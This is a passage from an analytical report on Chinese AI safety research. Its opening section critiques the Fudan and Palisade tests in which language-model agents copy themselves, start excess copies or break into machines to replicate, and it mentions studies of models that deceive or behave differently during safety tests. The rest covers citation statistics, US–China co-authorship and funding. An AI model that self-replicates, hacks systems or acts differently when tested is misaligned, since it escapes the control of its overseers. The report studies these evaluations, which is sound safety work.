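| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 66 | 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues consider a simple success rate a poor measure of risk because it would rate all three models equally. Their own score also has a weakness, because it can depend heavily on a single trial. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial. If two copies were enough, as Claude's results suggest, that trial must have produced at least 20 of the 38 copies. It therefore accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's score.

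Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. "Wasteful use of servers" would describe the behaviour in this task more accurately. The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so their weights were never copied, and an agent that starts six copies when two would be enough isn't necessarily trying to spread.

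Performance also depended heavily on the situation. In a second task, which put the agent's service at risk of removal, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen 2.5 72B did so in none.

Other conclusions need checking against the paper's tables. Zhang and colleagues say the Claude models stopped copying when the instructions prohibited using the system's resources. The table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

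They also say that step-by-step reasoning makes excessive copying less likely. In the first task, Qwen3 32B made too many copies in eight of ten trials with reasoning and in all ten without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the second task, the paper gives a risk score of 0.70 to the version with reasoning and 0.85 to the version without it. But given the latter's other results, the formula allows a score of at most 0.70, so either the score or the figures behind it must be wrong. If the two scores have been swapped, reasoning made the result worse.

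Other Chinese teams study these risks. According to the references in Zhang and colleagues' paper, members of the Fudan group have since written about deceptive behaviour and about models that act differently during safety tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* comes mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### How the Chinese tests compare with Western ones

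The Chinese teams took many of their questions and tools from Western evaluators. METR and Google DeepMind had already described how an AI system might spread by acquiring resources and copying itself, and both they and OpenAI had tested parts of that process. Shanghai AI Lab ran some of its tests with software from the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and took its hacking puzzles from Cybench, an American benchmark.

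Fudan's main innovation was to test the whole process of a system copying itself. Earlier tests had mostly split the process into separate tasks and had the system install a small, unrelated model instead of itself. Pan and colleagues also published their control program, so other researchers can check or repeat the work. They complained that the companies had not released enough detail to explain why the results differed.

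The closest thing to an independent confirmation is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the American group Palisade Research. In its tests, the model received no login and had to break into the target computer before it could copy anything.

| Evaluator | Model tested | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | Install a small open model and a web agent, as separate tasks | Completed neither |
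| OpenAI | o1 | Set up a small open model, among other tasks | Failed the main tasks but did well on smaller ones |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Complete separate tasks, from obtaining resources to staying in operation | Better than even odds of success within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks |
| Fudan University | 32 open-weight models | Copy itself to a machine it could log in to | 11 succeeded at least once |
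| Palisade Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Break into a machine and set up a Qwen model there | Succeeded in 81% of trials, excluding refusals |

Air and colleagues partly answer the objection that the Fudan systems had too much help. But each of their targets had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, so the experiment does not show how a model would fare against a well-protected network. Such results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of trials, compared with 81% for the version released nine months later.

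The first Fudan paper recorded no refusals in 20 trials and urged developers to train models to refuse. In the later Palisade tests, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 122B refused in 77 of 124 trials. It may have been refusing to hack rather than to replicate, since the Palisade tests, unlike the Fudan task, involved a break-in.

No one seems to have independently rerun the original Fudan trials. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, cites them but defines its own levels of replication and persistence.

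Western developers also disagree about how much autonomous replication matters. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists autonomous replication among the subjects that several developers added to their safety frameworks in 2025.

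### Why Chinese researchers took up these risks

Chinese papers on frontier safety had already multiplied around the start of 2024, before the Fudan study. The best-supported explanation for the replication work is that suitable models became available, though this does not explain why researchers wanted to do it. The Fudan team needed models that it could run and copy on its own machines. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 on 19 September 2024, and the log of one successful trial is dated 7 November, seven weeks later. The follow-up found that some models released as early as June 2024 could already do the task.

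Western research and international statements probably did much to motivate the studies. Pan and colleagues present their first study as a response to the reassuring results from OpenAI and Google. Their second cites a ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and a statement on red lines signed by the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. This is good evidence of how the team justified its work but weaker evidence of what prompted it, because researchers usually write their introductions after choosing a subject.

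There is more direct evidence that the spread of AI agents motivated the later work. Liu and colleagues give it as one of four reasons for updating the Shanghai report, along with more capable models, newly recognised risks and the growing use of open-weight models. They don't mention government demand, although the lab is state-backed. Their reasons for the update don't show whether official priorities influenced the original decision to study these risks.

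The Fudan team may also have wanted recognition. On the Fudan website, they list the study's coverage in the international press and present self-replication as a milestone towards human-level AI, with possible benefits for planetary exploration and synthetic biology. They also warn there that uncontrolled replication could threaten humanity. The team wrote the page after the experiments, so it is better evidence of how they promoted the work than of why they began it.

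## How often Chinese safety papers are cited, and by whom

A Chinese safety paper is almost as likely as an American one to rank among the most cited of its year, yet American papers have far more citations on average. For 2019–2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reports 48.1 citations per American paper and 35.5 per Chinese paper. It also counts 1,643 American and 916 Chinese top-cited articles. Dividing these by each country's total gives nearly equal rates:

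American papers: 1,643 ÷ 11,829 = 13.9%

Chinese papers: 916 ÷ 6,772 = 13.5%

Britain's rate is 12.7%, Germany's 10.2% and India's 4.3%. Australia does much better than any of them, at 19.4%.

### Where the gap in averages lies

Since the rates are so close, most of the gap must come from how many citations the papers in each group have. ETO gives averages for all papers and for top-cited ones, and subtraction gives the average for the rest.

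| | American papers | Citations per American paper | Chinese papers | Citations per Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cited | 1,643 | 235.3 | 916 | 171.8 |
| All others | 10,186 | 17.9 | 5,856 | 14.2 |
| Total | 11,829 | 48.1 | 6,772 | 35.5 |

Top-cited papers account for about three-quarters of the gap of 12.6 citations. The slightly higher American rate explains only about half a citation.

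A few famous papers could have a large effect on the average. If 20 of the American papers had 5,000 citations each, for example, removing them would lower the American top-cited average from 235 to about 177, close to China's 172. This example is hypothetical because ETO's tables don't list individual papers, but its figures for organisations suggest that the most famous work is mostly American.

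| Organisation | Top-cited articles | Share of its safety papers | Citations per top-cited article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 145 | 25% | 162.9 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 126 | 20% | 365.7 |
| Google | 119 | 33% | 540.0 |
| Stanford University | 93 | 21% | 246.1 |
| Microsoft | 86 | 26% | 304.7 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 83 | 17% | 211.3 |

Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles of any organisation, but the fewest citations per top-cited article among the leading ten. Its papers outside the top-cited group average about 22 citations, nearly as many as Carnegie Mellon's 24. Google's 119 top-cited articles received about one in six citations to American top-cited work, if all 119 count as American.

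Safety papers from Chinese companies are cited more than the national average. Alibaba's papers average 77.9 citations, Tencent's 73.6 and Baidu's 63.1. All three averages are higher than Amazon's (59) and IBM's (45) but well below Google's (199.5).

### Newer papers have had less time

Papers collect citations for years, and Chinese safety papers are newer on average because China's output has grown faster. If output in both countries grew steadily, about 55% of the Chinese papers date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones.

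Suppose every paper gained 15 citations a year, so that papers from 2019 had 90 and papers from 2024 had 15. The American average would then be 48.1, the same as the real figure, and the Chinese average would be 39.8. The age of the papers alone would explain about two-thirds of the gap.

Age also affects the average for top-cited articles, because ETO ranks each year's articles separately and a new article can qualify with far fewer citations than an old one. Reducing the American averages in the same proportion gives an expected average of 195 citations for top-cited Chinese articles and 14.8 for other Chinese articles. The actual averages are 172 and 14.2, so the other articles are cited about as often as their age would suggest, and most of the unexplained gap is among the top-cited ones.

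This estimate is rough. If papers written after ChatGPT's release attracted citations unusually fast, age explains less of the gap. Research on autonomy, such as self-driving cars, somewhat supports the age explanation. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits the United States and China with about 26% each of the top-cited articles in that field. The American ones average 143 citations and the Chinese ones 120. Chinese output grew faster there too, and the same calculation predicts a Chinese average of 118.

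ETO's figures stop at 2024, so they don't include the newest Chinese work. By mid-2026, Concordia AI's database was growing by 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

### Top-cited shares in earlier editions

American authors had a much larger share of top-cited articles in ETO's first edition than in the latest one. The last two columns below show how often each country's papers were top-cited. The figures for 2019–2024 use exact counts. The others are estimates, made by dividing the country's share of top-cited articles by its share of all safety articles and multiplying by 10%.

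| Period | American share of top-cited articles | Chinese share | American papers that were top-cited | Chinese papers that were top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 58% | 20% | 14.5% | 16.7% |
| 2018–2023 | 44% | 18% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% | 13.9% | 13.5% |

Missing affiliations and data revisions lowered the American share of all safety papers, and probably lowered the American share of top-cited ones too. ETO described the fall in the share of all safety papers as "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors, and said it might not be meaningful. In ETO's published figures, however, the American share fell 16 points relative to Europe's, which rose from 15% to 17%. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with recalculated ones for the earlier period.

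China's rate was higher than America's in the first edition but has since fallen by more than rounding can explain. Rapid growth may have brought in more papers that few people cite, or ETO's new software may have found Chinese affiliations for obscure papers that previously had none listed.

### Field size, surveys and joint papers

A paper's subject affects how many people might cite it. In the 2018–2023 edition, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles 16, so a laboratory that switched to safety could raise its average without doing better research. Averages also vary among subjects within safety and close to it. ETO reports 25.9 citations per Chinese article on adversarial machine learning, compared with 35.5 per Chinese safety article.

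Surveys and benchmarks often collect more citations than original experiments. An author can cite one survey instead of 50 papers on jailbreaks, and anyone who tests a defence on a benchmark normally cites the benchmark. In a group of 100 papers, one survey with 3,000 citations adds 30 to the group's average. Such work is useful, but its citations don't show that the authors discovered anything. The two countries have only about 2,500 top-cited articles, so an analyst could sort them by type.

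Joint papers make China and the United States look more alike, because the Emerging Technology Observatory credits each one in full to both countries. If 220 of the top-cited safety articles had authors in both countries, removing them would leave 1,423 American and 696 Chinese articles. The ratio of Chinese to American articles would fall from 0.56 to 0.49.

### Citations from within China

Researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) reports that Chinese articles in leading scientific journals receive 57.2% of their citations from China, while American articles receive 37.1% of theirs from the United States.

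A large country will supply many of its own citations even if nobody favours domestic work. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the share that a country's size would predict:

home bias = share of citations from home − country's share of the world's papers

They applied this to 3.75 million articles published in 461 journals from 2000 to 2021, and to 202 million citations to those articles. The results imply an expected home share of 14.9% for China and 21.2% for the United States, which leaves a home bias of 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. China's home bias was the largest of any country in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science, and neither distance nor language explained it.

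Qiu and colleagues then cut each country's home citations to the expected number. This removes 42% of China's citations and moves it from second place in the world to fourth, behind Britain and Germany. The correction is severe because it discounts every extra home citation. Some may reflect favours or pressure to cite senior colleagues, but others go to the most relevant work.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. By their measure, China's home bias is low compared with that of four other major countries, and it has been falling. They took a network of about 45 million publications and shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references, number of citations and relevant publication dates. They then divided the actual home share by the share in the shuffled network.

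Much of the disagreement probably arises because one study subtracts and the other divides. The two methods can give opposite trends for the same data, as these invented figures show.

| | Expected home share | Actual home share | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Later | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2 |

The maximum possible ratio also falls as a country's expected share rises. If the expected share is 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2. The choice between the ratio and the difference also affects how countries rank. In Qiu and colleagues' data, China has a larger difference than India, but India has a larger ratio (about 7.4, compared with 3.8 for China).

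The difference is more useful for correcting a citation count, because it shows how large the excess is. Neither study fully separates favouritism from expertise, a limitation Deng and colleagues acknowledge. If Chinese groups lead a subject, as they do in adversarial machine learning, anyone writing on it has good reason to cite them.

The 42.3 points probably don't apply to AI safety, because the 461 journals don't include the conferences and preprint sites where much safety research appears. If the correction did apply, the averages would fall to about 20 citations per Chinese safety paper and 40 per American one, and the gap would widen from 12.6 to about 20. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, since China's home bias appeared in nearly every field.

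Older CSET data on AI in general show that highly cited Chinese publications received only 35% of their citations from outside China. An analyst could measure this share for safety research by looking up the affiliations of researchers who cite China's 916 top-cited articles.

### High-impact AI research in the 2010s

The same CSET study found that, among the world's most cited 5% of AI papers, China produced half as many as the United States in 2010 and about the same number in 2019.

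CSET also identified the subjects that made up a disproportionate share of each country's highly cited and leading-conference papers. For China, these included general computer vision and uses of AI in surveillance and industry. For the United States, they included new deep learning methods, as well as AI ethics and safety.

That pattern fits the small number of Chinese safety papers at the time, but the data are out of date. They end three years before ChatGPT, and most of the Chinese safety papers in ETO's latest edition are newer. The study also combines ethics with safety, so it can't show how far China trailed in safety alone.

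More recent figures for AI as a whole favour China. Hung credits China with about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025 and finds that Chinese papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2018. The citation averages need checking, though, because Hung gives China about 38 citations per paper for 2025, which is implausibly high for papers at most about a year old. The figures are also weak evidence about safety research, where the United States still has a large lead in top-cited papers.

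### Signs of use beyond citation counts

A citation in a major review can show that experts found a paper useful, even if it has few citations elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 1,451 references, but there seems to be no published count of how many are to Chinese work. Such a count could be compared only roughly with ETO's figure of 16% for the Chinese share of top-cited articles, because the safety report also covers subjects such as jobs.

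Chinese experts helped produce the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a Chinese nominee on the advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua among the 24 senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in the writing group. None of the 18 companies that reviewed it is Chinese. Chinese participants could point out work that others had missed, but their involvement isn't evidence that the report relies on Chinese papers.

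Systematic evidence is also lacking on how often papers from Western laboratories cite Chinese safety papers. An analyst could count the Chinese papers cited in the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in one year. Noting how each one was used would help, because building on a method is stronger evidence of influence than listing it as related work.

Awards are another sign of recognition, and they come sooner than citations. The Peking University alignment paper on why safety training wears off won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, an international conference. Comparing countries would require counting awards for safety papers across several conferences and years, then dividing by the number of papers each country had accepted.

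### Do Western researchers overlook Chinese papers?

The best evidence that American scientists overlook Chinese work comes from chemistry. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* that Chinese articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. The shortfall was still 28% after controlling for the quality of the research. Only Chinese researchers with unusually deep American networks overcame any of it.

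A similar shortfall in AI safety would explain only part of the gap in averages. If American researchers normally supplied 40% of a paper's citations and cited Chinese work 28% less, a Chinese paper would lose about 11% of its total, which would lower an average of 40 citations to 35.5.

Chinese papers can also appear to benefit from home bias when foreign researchers under-cite them. Suppose a Chinese paper would receive 20 citations from China and 80 from other countries if everyone cited it fairly. If foreign researchers cited it only 40 times, the Chinese share would rise from 20% to 33% without any favouritism in China. Deng and colleagues' data are consistent with some foreign neglect. Chinese papers receive a larger share of their citations from home than American papers do, even though Chinese authors do not devote a larger share of their references to domestic work than American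 authors do.

For AI safety itself, the evidence is anecdotal. According to The Cognitive Revolution, speakers at an event in China presented work by METR, Redwood Research and other Western groups as prior work and inspiration, and one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American discussion of AI safety and report on it every day. By the same account, no American news outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university. This suggests that people in China pay more attention to Western safety work than people in the West pay to Chinese work, although news coverage is a poor guide to what researchers read.

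Western safety researchers may overlook less Chinese work than chemists do, because most of the relevant papers are in English and free online. A fair test would pair Chinese and American safety papers from the same conference, year and subject, with similar reviewer scores. If the Chinese papers received fewer citations from American authors, differences in quality or age would be unlikely to explain the gap.

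## Safety papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers

In February 2024, researchers in the United States, Canada, China and Switzerland posted *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues), a preprint about AI agents that carry out scientific experiments. It warns that such an agent could make a dangerous substance by accident, or for a malicious user who requests it in harmless-looking parts. It proposes licensing users, auditing usage logs, and requiring approval from a committee of experts before an agent uses its riskiest tools.

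Two of the 13 authors, Tongxin Yuan and Professor Zhuosheng Zhang, were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yuan was one of five first authors who contributed equally. The other four were at Yale, the US National Institutes of Health and the Canadian institute Mila. Zhang is tenth on the list, and Mark Gerstein of Yale is last. Yuan had relevant experience as lead author of R-Judge, a test of whether language models recognise risks in what agents do. The authors don't seem to have said publicly how the collaboration began.

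*Risks of AI scientists*, by Tang, Jin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Communications* in September 2025 as a revised version of a preprint. The preprint included an example of a jailbreak about making an illegal drug, but the corresponding passage in the journal describes such attacks only in general terms. The journal version also lists the OPPO Research Institute in Shenzhen as an affiliation and no longer lists ETH Zürich, probably because one author changed jobs. A paper can therefore gain a Chinese affiliation without adding a new Chinese collaborator.

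### How common joint papers are

There seems to be no published count of joint US–China safety papers that runs to 2026, and the best evidence stops in 2022. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and kept that position through 2022. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

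More recent figures cover AI as a whole. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to ETO data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 134 of 4,497 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, as did 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

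### Salton's index

Raw counts of joint papers are misleading because they tend to rise whenever either country publishes more. ETO's Country Activity Tracker showed about 3% more joint AI papers in 2021 than in 2020. The whole field was growing rapidly at the time, so joint papers may well have become a smaller share of it.

Salton's index adjusts for the size of both countries' output:

Salton's index = joint papers ÷ √(American papers × Chinese papers)

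Both totals include the joint papers. The index is 0 if the countries never work together and 1 if every paper is joint. These figures are invented:

| | American papers | Chinese papers | Joint papers | Joint share of American papers | Joint share of Chinese papers | Salton's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 10% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Later year | 1,600 | 1,600 | 160 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |

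In the earlier year, the index is 100 ÷ √(1,000 × 400), or 100 ÷ 632. The number of joint papers then rises by 60%, but the index falls by more than a third. The joint share of American papers stays the same, while the joint share of Chinese papers falls sharply. The index is the geometric mean of these two shares, so it falls less than the Chinese share does.

Given ETO's growth rates for American and Chinese safety papers from 2019 to 2024, joint papers would have had to grow by a factor of √(1.66 × 4.65), or about 2.8, for the index to stay level.

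The index also gives a rough upper bound on joint safety papers. Even if all 46,000 joint AI papers dated from 2019–2024, the index for AI as a whole would be only 0.13, based on ETO's national totals for those years. If safety research had the same index, the two countries would have about 1,200 joint safety papers, or 10% of the American safety total and 18% of the Chinese one. The true number could be higher if safety researchers collaborate across borders more than other AI researchers do.

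Missing affiliations lower the index. Suppose a database lacks 20% of American affiliations and 20% of Chinese ones, at random. A search still finds roughly 80% of each country's papers, but only 64% of the joint ones, because a joint paper needs both affiliations on record to be counted. This makes the index a fifth too low. The problem matters most for the newest papers, whose records are often the least complete.

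Some joint papers involve little international contact. A researcher with posts in both countries can produce one alone, and a Beijing team from Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia can produce one if Microsoft Research Asia is counted as American.

### Pressures on collaboration since 2018

The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors pursued the theft of trade secrets and also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese positions or grants, though several of the cases against scientists failed. Critics expected the programme to scare researchers away from working with Chinese colleagues. A Japanese government report found that joint US–China papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, the first fall in 28 years. Joint AI papers rose slightly that year. The pandemic had also stopped most travel, so neither figure isolates the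 effect of the prosecutions.

In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years. They limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which the American government says include AI. The agreement covers cooperation between government agencies, and two professors don't need it to write a paper together, so a large direct effect on co-authorship would be surprising. The NeurIPS figures show no clear effect, but they are an early test. Authors submitted their 2025 papers only about five months after the renewal, and many of the collaborations must have started before it.

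American visa and funding rules directly affect individual researchers. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts research funding for people who take part in foreign talent programmes that the US government considers malign. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may also ask academics to check their collaborators against sanctions lists and their research topics against export controls.

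Visa limits could raise or lower the number of joint papers, though many people expect them to lower it. If a student from Shanghai moves to Stanford and writes a paper with her supervisor there, the paper counts as purely American, but if she can't get a visa and works with the same supervisor from Shanghai, it counts as joint. Over a longer period, visa limits would probably lead to fewer lasting partnerships, because researchers would spend fewer years in the same laboratory. A growing share of Chinese-trained researchers stay in China, which is consistent with this, but better jobs there could also explain it.

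China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, and anyone who wants to send data classed as "important" abroad must first pass a government security assessment. A joint paper on public models and published test questions is unlikely to need an assessment, but a study of real conversations with a Chinese chatbot might. In early 2025 the press reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Both the law and the travel advice could plausibly discourage joint work, but the NeurIPS figures don't distinguish their effects from those of the American rules.

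Conference rules became a further obstacle in March 2026, when NeurIPS announced a policy that effectively banned papers from organisations under American sanctions, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned and that the China Computer Federation had urged a boycott unless the rule changed.

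The NeurIPS organisers apologised on 27 March, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) explained that its handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It changed the link and said its policy was again the same as in earlier years.

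The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential federation of scientists, still will not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists' work, The Wire China reported in April. One researcher at a Chinese university told the magazine that he was unsure whether to submit, and that his collaborators in other regions and companies had different priorities. A joint team has to agree on one conference, so a few reluctant authors can prevent a paper from being submitted to NeurIPS.

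The conference takes place in December, and no count of its joint papers seems to be available yet. Researchers could have sent their joint papers to ICLR or ICML instead, so a drop in the count would not by itself show that they had stopped working together. An analyst would need to count joint papers at all three conferences.

### Which safety topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research the United States and China could do together without making either less secure. They consider four dangers. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, since methods such as training on human feedback make models more useful as well as safer. It could help one country catch up with the other. It could expose secrets, for example if a study of AI-driven cyberattacks required details of a country's power grid. A partner could also sabotage the work, perhaps by planting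 a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these dangers to four areas of research and judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws |
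| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state steers the standard to suit its own interests | Write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build more capable models | Share software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Testers reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers |

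Verification is relatively safe because it mostly confirms claims a developer has already made. Evaluation can uncover new abilities, and its methods can be valuable in themselves. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers have since built step-by-step thinking into their reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous skill could also help someone build a model with that skill by measuring their progress.

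Some sharing of this kind already happens. Shanghai AI Lab has used the British government's testing software, which is among the safer kinds of infrastructure to share. The steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The safeguards in the paper on AI scientists are also close to protocols, and the work did not include developing or testing attacks on real systems.

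Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ranking doesn't show which areas the countries should work on. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, starts from the benefits. In *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), he calls for joint research, incident reporting and adversarial testing. He would leave biased algorithms and unsafe self-driving cars to each country and reserve cooperation for dangers that cross borders, such as biological weapons and automated cyberattacks.

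These approaches conflict over evaluations. Tests for bias are easy to share, but a biased hiring program in one country does little harm in the other. Tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons matter to both countries, but they are among the riskiest to share. The choice depends partly on whether researchers can separate protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge. The United States managed this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

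Many American objections concern the second danger, helping a rival catch up. If the United States leads in a method for making models reliable, sharing it could also make Chinese military systems more reliable. The government's position has hardened in that direction, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus article from the University of California San Diego. The article argues that renaming "safety" bodies as "security" bodies turns a shared risk into a competition. Support for cooperation also comes from outside academia. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, favors seeking common ground with China on loss of control. Its writers include a retired FBI agent and a former Pentagon AI official.

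Chinese researchers also have reasons for caution. None of Bucknall's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ranking may understate risks that matter more to China, such as those of sharing verification research. A tool that confirms how many chips a data centre uses could support a treaty, but it could also help American officials enforce controls on chip exports to China. The Chinese government might therefore consider verification one of the hardest areas to share, even if it reveals nothing about how to build a better model.

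Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after their governments' last one. To cooperate on sensitive tests without much trust, each country could test its own models under a common protocol and share only the results. The other side would still need a way to check those results, and Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep the test questions private.

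## How the Chinese state funds AI safety research

Researchers at universities and state institutes write most Chinese AI safety papers, so the state pays for much of the research through grants, salaries and equipment. Nobody seems to have published a total for this spending. Chinese funders often call for proposals on explainable, trustworthy or secure AI, but those terms also cover much besides safety.

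### The plan for explainable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. Its major research plans each issue yearly calls for proposals on one theme, and one plan covers "explainable and generalizable" AI. This plan targets three weaknesses of current systems: poor robustness, poor explainability, and dependence on large amounts of data. The first two are standard subjects of safety research. NSFC also wants the plan to support China's dominant position in technological competition.

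NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), translated by CSET, lists three sizes of project. Funding amounts are in yuan and cover direct research costs.

| Type of project | Number planned | Amount each | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation (exploratory) | about 15 | 0.4 million | 3 years | 6 million |
| Key support | about 6 | 3 million | 4 years | 18 million |
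| Integration | about 3 | 8–12 million | 4 years | 24–36 million |
| All | about 24 | | | 48–60 million |

The whole call is worth about $6.7 million to $8.3 million at the exchange rate CSET gives.

None of its 17 topics is about alignment, jailbreaks, backdoors or dangerous capabilities. The closest are two of the five topics for exploratory projects: the theory of how neural networks learn, including how to detect inputs unlike the training data, and the mechanisms of large models, such as step-by-step reasoning. An interpretability researcher could apply under either, but exploratory projects receive 10% to 13% of the money. At least half goes to the integration projects, which cover a new design for large language models, the properties of structural materials, and an operating system that adapts to its physical surroundings.

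Explainability in this plan is often a tool for science. One topic is explainable models of chemical reactions, and another is explainable diagnosis of rare diseases. ETO counts explainability as safety research, so its filter might accept the resulting papers, although they would do little to help a developer keep control of an AI agent.

The total NSFC intended to spend on the plan's small exploratory projects fell by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. According to the 2022 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, it intended to fund 20 to 25 of them at about 0.8 million yuan each. The 2022 guide also included a topic on provably secure privacy protection, which is missing from the 2025 guide. Medicine, biology, physics and materials science were already prominent in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). The 2026 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*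 (2026), still includes the aims on robustness and explainability.

This plan is a tiny part of what NSFC funds. The Foundation expected to back nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026), and researchers propose their own subjects for many of its ordinary grants. If 0.5% of all these projects were about AI safety, that would be about 350 projects, roughly 15 times as many as in the whole 2025 call on explainable AI. The plan is therefore better evidence of what research NSFC asks for than of how much safety research it supports.

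### "Trustworthy", "controllable" and "secure"

The Ministry of Science and Technology's grant system also lists calls for a national major project on new-generation AI. The 2026 guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, sets six tasks in four research directions, each to be finished in two years. The project's overall goal is world-leading AI for the economy and national defence, and a fairly complete set of laws and ethical norms. One task, on AI agents for scientific research, makes safety a condition. The agents must propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results, and a central system must be able to schedule them and run them safely.

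"Trustworthy" means different things in different calls. In an NSFC plan on intelligent software, *面向人机物融合的智能化软件基础研究重大研究计划2025年度项目指南* (2025), it refers mainly to software whose quality can still be verified by engineers when its behaviour is partly unpredictable. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), He Jifeng, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses the word more broadly. He stresses explainability, verifiability and traceability, and recommends both mathematical proofs and alignment methods.

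"Controllable" (*kekong*) is even more ambiguous. Jiangsu province's 2026 guide, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, uses the word in two senses. The province wants an "independent and controllable" innovation system, which in Chinese policy normally means one that doesn't depend on foreign technology. It also wants "safe, trustworthy, compliant and controllable" language models for industry. The targets for those models include 20% better accuracy than a general model and a response time of at most 50 milliseconds, both of which a team could meet without making its model any safer.

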